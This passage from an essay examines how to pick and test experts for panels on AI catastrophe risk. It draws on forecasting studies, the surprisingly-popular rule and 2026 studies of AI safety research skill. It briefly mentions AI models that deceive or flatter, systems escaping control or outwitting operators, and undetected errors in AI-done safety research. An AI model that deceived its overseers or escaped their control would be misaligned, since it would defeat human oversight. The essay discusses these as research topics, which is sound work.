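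They then asked two separate teams of proven forecasters how many American lives various pandemic policies would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their pooled forecasts of COVID-19 deaths without a new policy were far too low. They forecast 280,000 deaths for 2020, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

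Karger and colleagues describe how reciprocal scoring can go wrong even without a shared mistake. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, but they would also win if they all said zero without doing any. The remedy is to include at least one person whom everyone expects to do the research.

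Private knowledge is another problem, because a forecaster gains nothing from a fact the other team hasn't seen. Large teams reduce this problem for obscure facts. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an article, the chance that all 50 miss it is only 0.5 percent. But a former employee of a frontier company who knew of an alarming secret test would score better by ignoring it, even though her knowledge may be the most useful on either team.

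The third method can sometimes find the right answer when only a minority gives it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. The podcast Data Skeptic uses the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65 percent of people say yes, and the average prediction is that 75 percent will. "No" gets 35 percent instead of the predicted 25, so it is the "surprisingly popular" answer. It is also correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also expect many others to get it wrong.

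According to MIT, the rule made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting on subjects including state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices. Seung told PsyPost that the rule is elitist in that it looks for people with expert knowledge, but that it "does not look at anyone's resume or academic degrees".

Choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted works only if somebody knows the right answer. If everyone shares the same mistake, there is no informed minority to find. On AI catastrophe, both sides believe they are the informed minority. Worried researchers think their colleagues haven't studied the arguments, and skeptics think theirs have followed a fashion. If 40 percent of researchers thought catastrophe likely but everyone guessed that only 30 percent did, the rule would select "likely", even though the gap might only mean that worried people keep quiet at work.

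### Direct tests of AI safety skill

Two studies from August 2026 measured how good people are at parts of AI safety research, so they bear on the first premise more directly than tests of ecologists do. In the first, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each set of proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

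At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments that a researcher had discussed with a partner and felt strongly confident about, even when compared with the judgments of someone outside that pair. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons in which the confident researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five. For the remaining 92 pairs of proposals, they estimate that another researcher would make the same choice 77 percent of the time. The best AI model they tested scored 60 percent.

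The 77 percent measures agreement between researchers, though it is often called human accuracy. If two researchers were equally accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, 77 percent agreement would mean that each was right about 87 percent of the time, by the formula above. But all ten researchers came from one fellowship and one research center. If they had learned the same tastes there, they could agree 77 percent of the time and be right only half the time. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones produce good research.

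Choosing the more confident judgments doesn't solve this. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012), people were more confident in common answers, whether or not those answers were correct. When most people were wrong, relying on the more confident of two people gave worse results than relying on the better performer.

The first figure, 53 percent, probably matters more to a committee. Before discussion, you could tell almost nothing from one researcher's high opinion of a proposal about what a colleague would think of it. Some of the disagreements were misreadings, which talking could fix. The largest group, 23 percent, came from different expectations about the same questions that divide people over catastrophe, such as how well a technique would generalize or how future AIs would behave.

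The second study measured results instead of opinions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small AI models, such as deception and flattery. For comparison, they collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the faults and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching.

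The contest was uneven because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at frontier companies might have done better. Yet on three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The scoring was strict, since an idea had to improve results on every one of several tests to score above zero. Still, a paper on a fault and a year or more of experience are evidently not enough to make someone's first idea for fixing it work.

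Neither study compared famous researchers with unknown ones, so neither shows directly whether reputation reflects skill. They do show that a committee can learn things about a candidate that her publications don't reveal. Neither study tested whether people can judge if a far more capable model would try to escape control.

### Whether tested skill carries over

Some skills carry over to similar tasks. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* reports that choosing people by their screening-test scores made teams modestly more accurate at a real face-identification task. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, point out that anyone who combines experts' opinions without regard to their performance assumes that the differences between them are only luck, which is a strong assumption when nobody has tested the experts.

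When forecasts can't be checked yet, scientists have also given more weight to experts who did better on questions with known answers. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* describes a 2013 study that did this for forecasts of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. But those experts could draw on measurements of ice sheets, and no such measurements exist for superhuman AI.

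A skeptic can therefore accept that some people are very good at near-term technical work and still deny that this is strong evidence about the chance of catastrophe. That work deals with systems people can test and correct, while the fear is about systems they can't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the results of much safety research are hard to check, so research done by AI could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, and leave everyone wrongly confident that a system is safe. Human experts who share training and assumptions could go wrong in the same way. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to beliefs about extinction, which also supports the skeptic.

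The best reply is that skill only has to carry over to part of the question. In the earlier example, the researcher could only place the chance that people would fail to stop the AI between 5 and 80 percent, so the chance of disaster ranged from 2 to 32 percent. Suppose people who have investigated real break-ins can narrow the chance of failing to stop the AI to between 10 and 40 percent. The chance of disaster then ranges from 4 to 16 percent, even though none of them can forecast a catastrophe.

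This reply works well for the next few years, when AI systems will probably still resemble those people have tested. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better forecasts would be worth having even if they looked only one to five years ahead. The reply gets weaker as the systems change, and the skeptic is right that nobody has earned special trust for a single estimate covering the whole century. So before outcomes are known, expert status can reflect more than popularity if it rests on separate judgments of tested work and the question is close to that work. Expert status is hard to distinguish from popularity when the question is the overall chance of extinction.

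### How to appoint experts now

A body that must choose a panel this year could start by splitting the subject into parts and finding something it can test in each.

| Part of the question | What candidates could be tested on | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| How models behave | Predicting the results of safety tests that are finished but unpublished | Systems far more capable than today's |
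| How fast they improve | Forecasting the scores that new models will reach within six months | Progress over decades |
| Whether people can contain them | Working out from the logs how a past break-in happened | A system that outwits its operators |
| How companies and governments respond | Forecasting whether a bill will pass or a company will delay a release | Reactions to a danger without precedent |

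Burgman and colleagues recommend that the people who need the advice set the test, and that its questions resemble those the panel will face. They suggest drawing questions from unpublished data. Only one of the 124 people in their workshops refused to be tested, though eminent people might be expected to refuse. The body should also give the test to some novices, to check that it measures expertise. It should try the questions out first, since a test that is too easy or too hard won't distinguish between the people who take it.

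Experts are not routinely tested, even when people's freedom depends on them. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined an Australian court case with 11 experts and found information about how well only three of them performed their methods. One of the three, a bloodstain specialist, classified stains on the witness stand and then conceded that some of the earlier classifications in the case were wrong.

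A short test should be used to exclude weak candidates, not to rank the good ones. On 25 yes-or-no questions, someone who is right 70 percent of the time will outscore someone who is right 60 percent of the time in only about 72 percent of cases.

The body should collect nominations while it prepares the test. It could write privately to perhaps 40 people from different fields and ask each to name three candidates, stating for each candidate one part of the subject and the work of theirs that the nominator has examined. A nomination that lists no such work should count for little. The body could also ask nominators to predict which names the others will put forward, an idea borrowed from Prelec and colleagues. Anyone who gets many more nominations than predicted deserves a closer look, because several nominators may have noticed someone who isn't yet famous. Nobody seems to have tried this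 for choosing panels, so it should only add names to the list.

When the body announces the panel, it should publish a paragraph on each member that gives the part of the subject they were chosen for, the evidence of their skill, and their employers, investments and funders. A reporter could then see, for example, that a member knows about break-ins but not about legislation. If the body chose someone to represent a region or an industry, it should say so.

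Once the panel is at work, each member should privately record probabilities for 20 or 30 events a year, discuss them with the others, and then record a second set. The panel can publish the spread of the second set alongside its reports, so that a minister can see when a quarter of the members are much more worried than the rest. Members should also write down their estimate of the chance of catastrophe and which events in the next two years would raise or lower it. Anyone can then check whether members revised their estimates when those events happened, even though the estimates themselves can't be scored.

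After two years, someone outside the panel should compare each member's forecasts with those from a simple rule, such as assuming that recent trends will continue. No one should lose their seat over one bad forecast, and a member chosen for knowledge of computer security shouldn't lose theirs over forecasts about Congress. But a member whose forecasts have been worse than the rule's across their own area, and who can't explain why, should give up the seat to a candidate who was nearly chosen.
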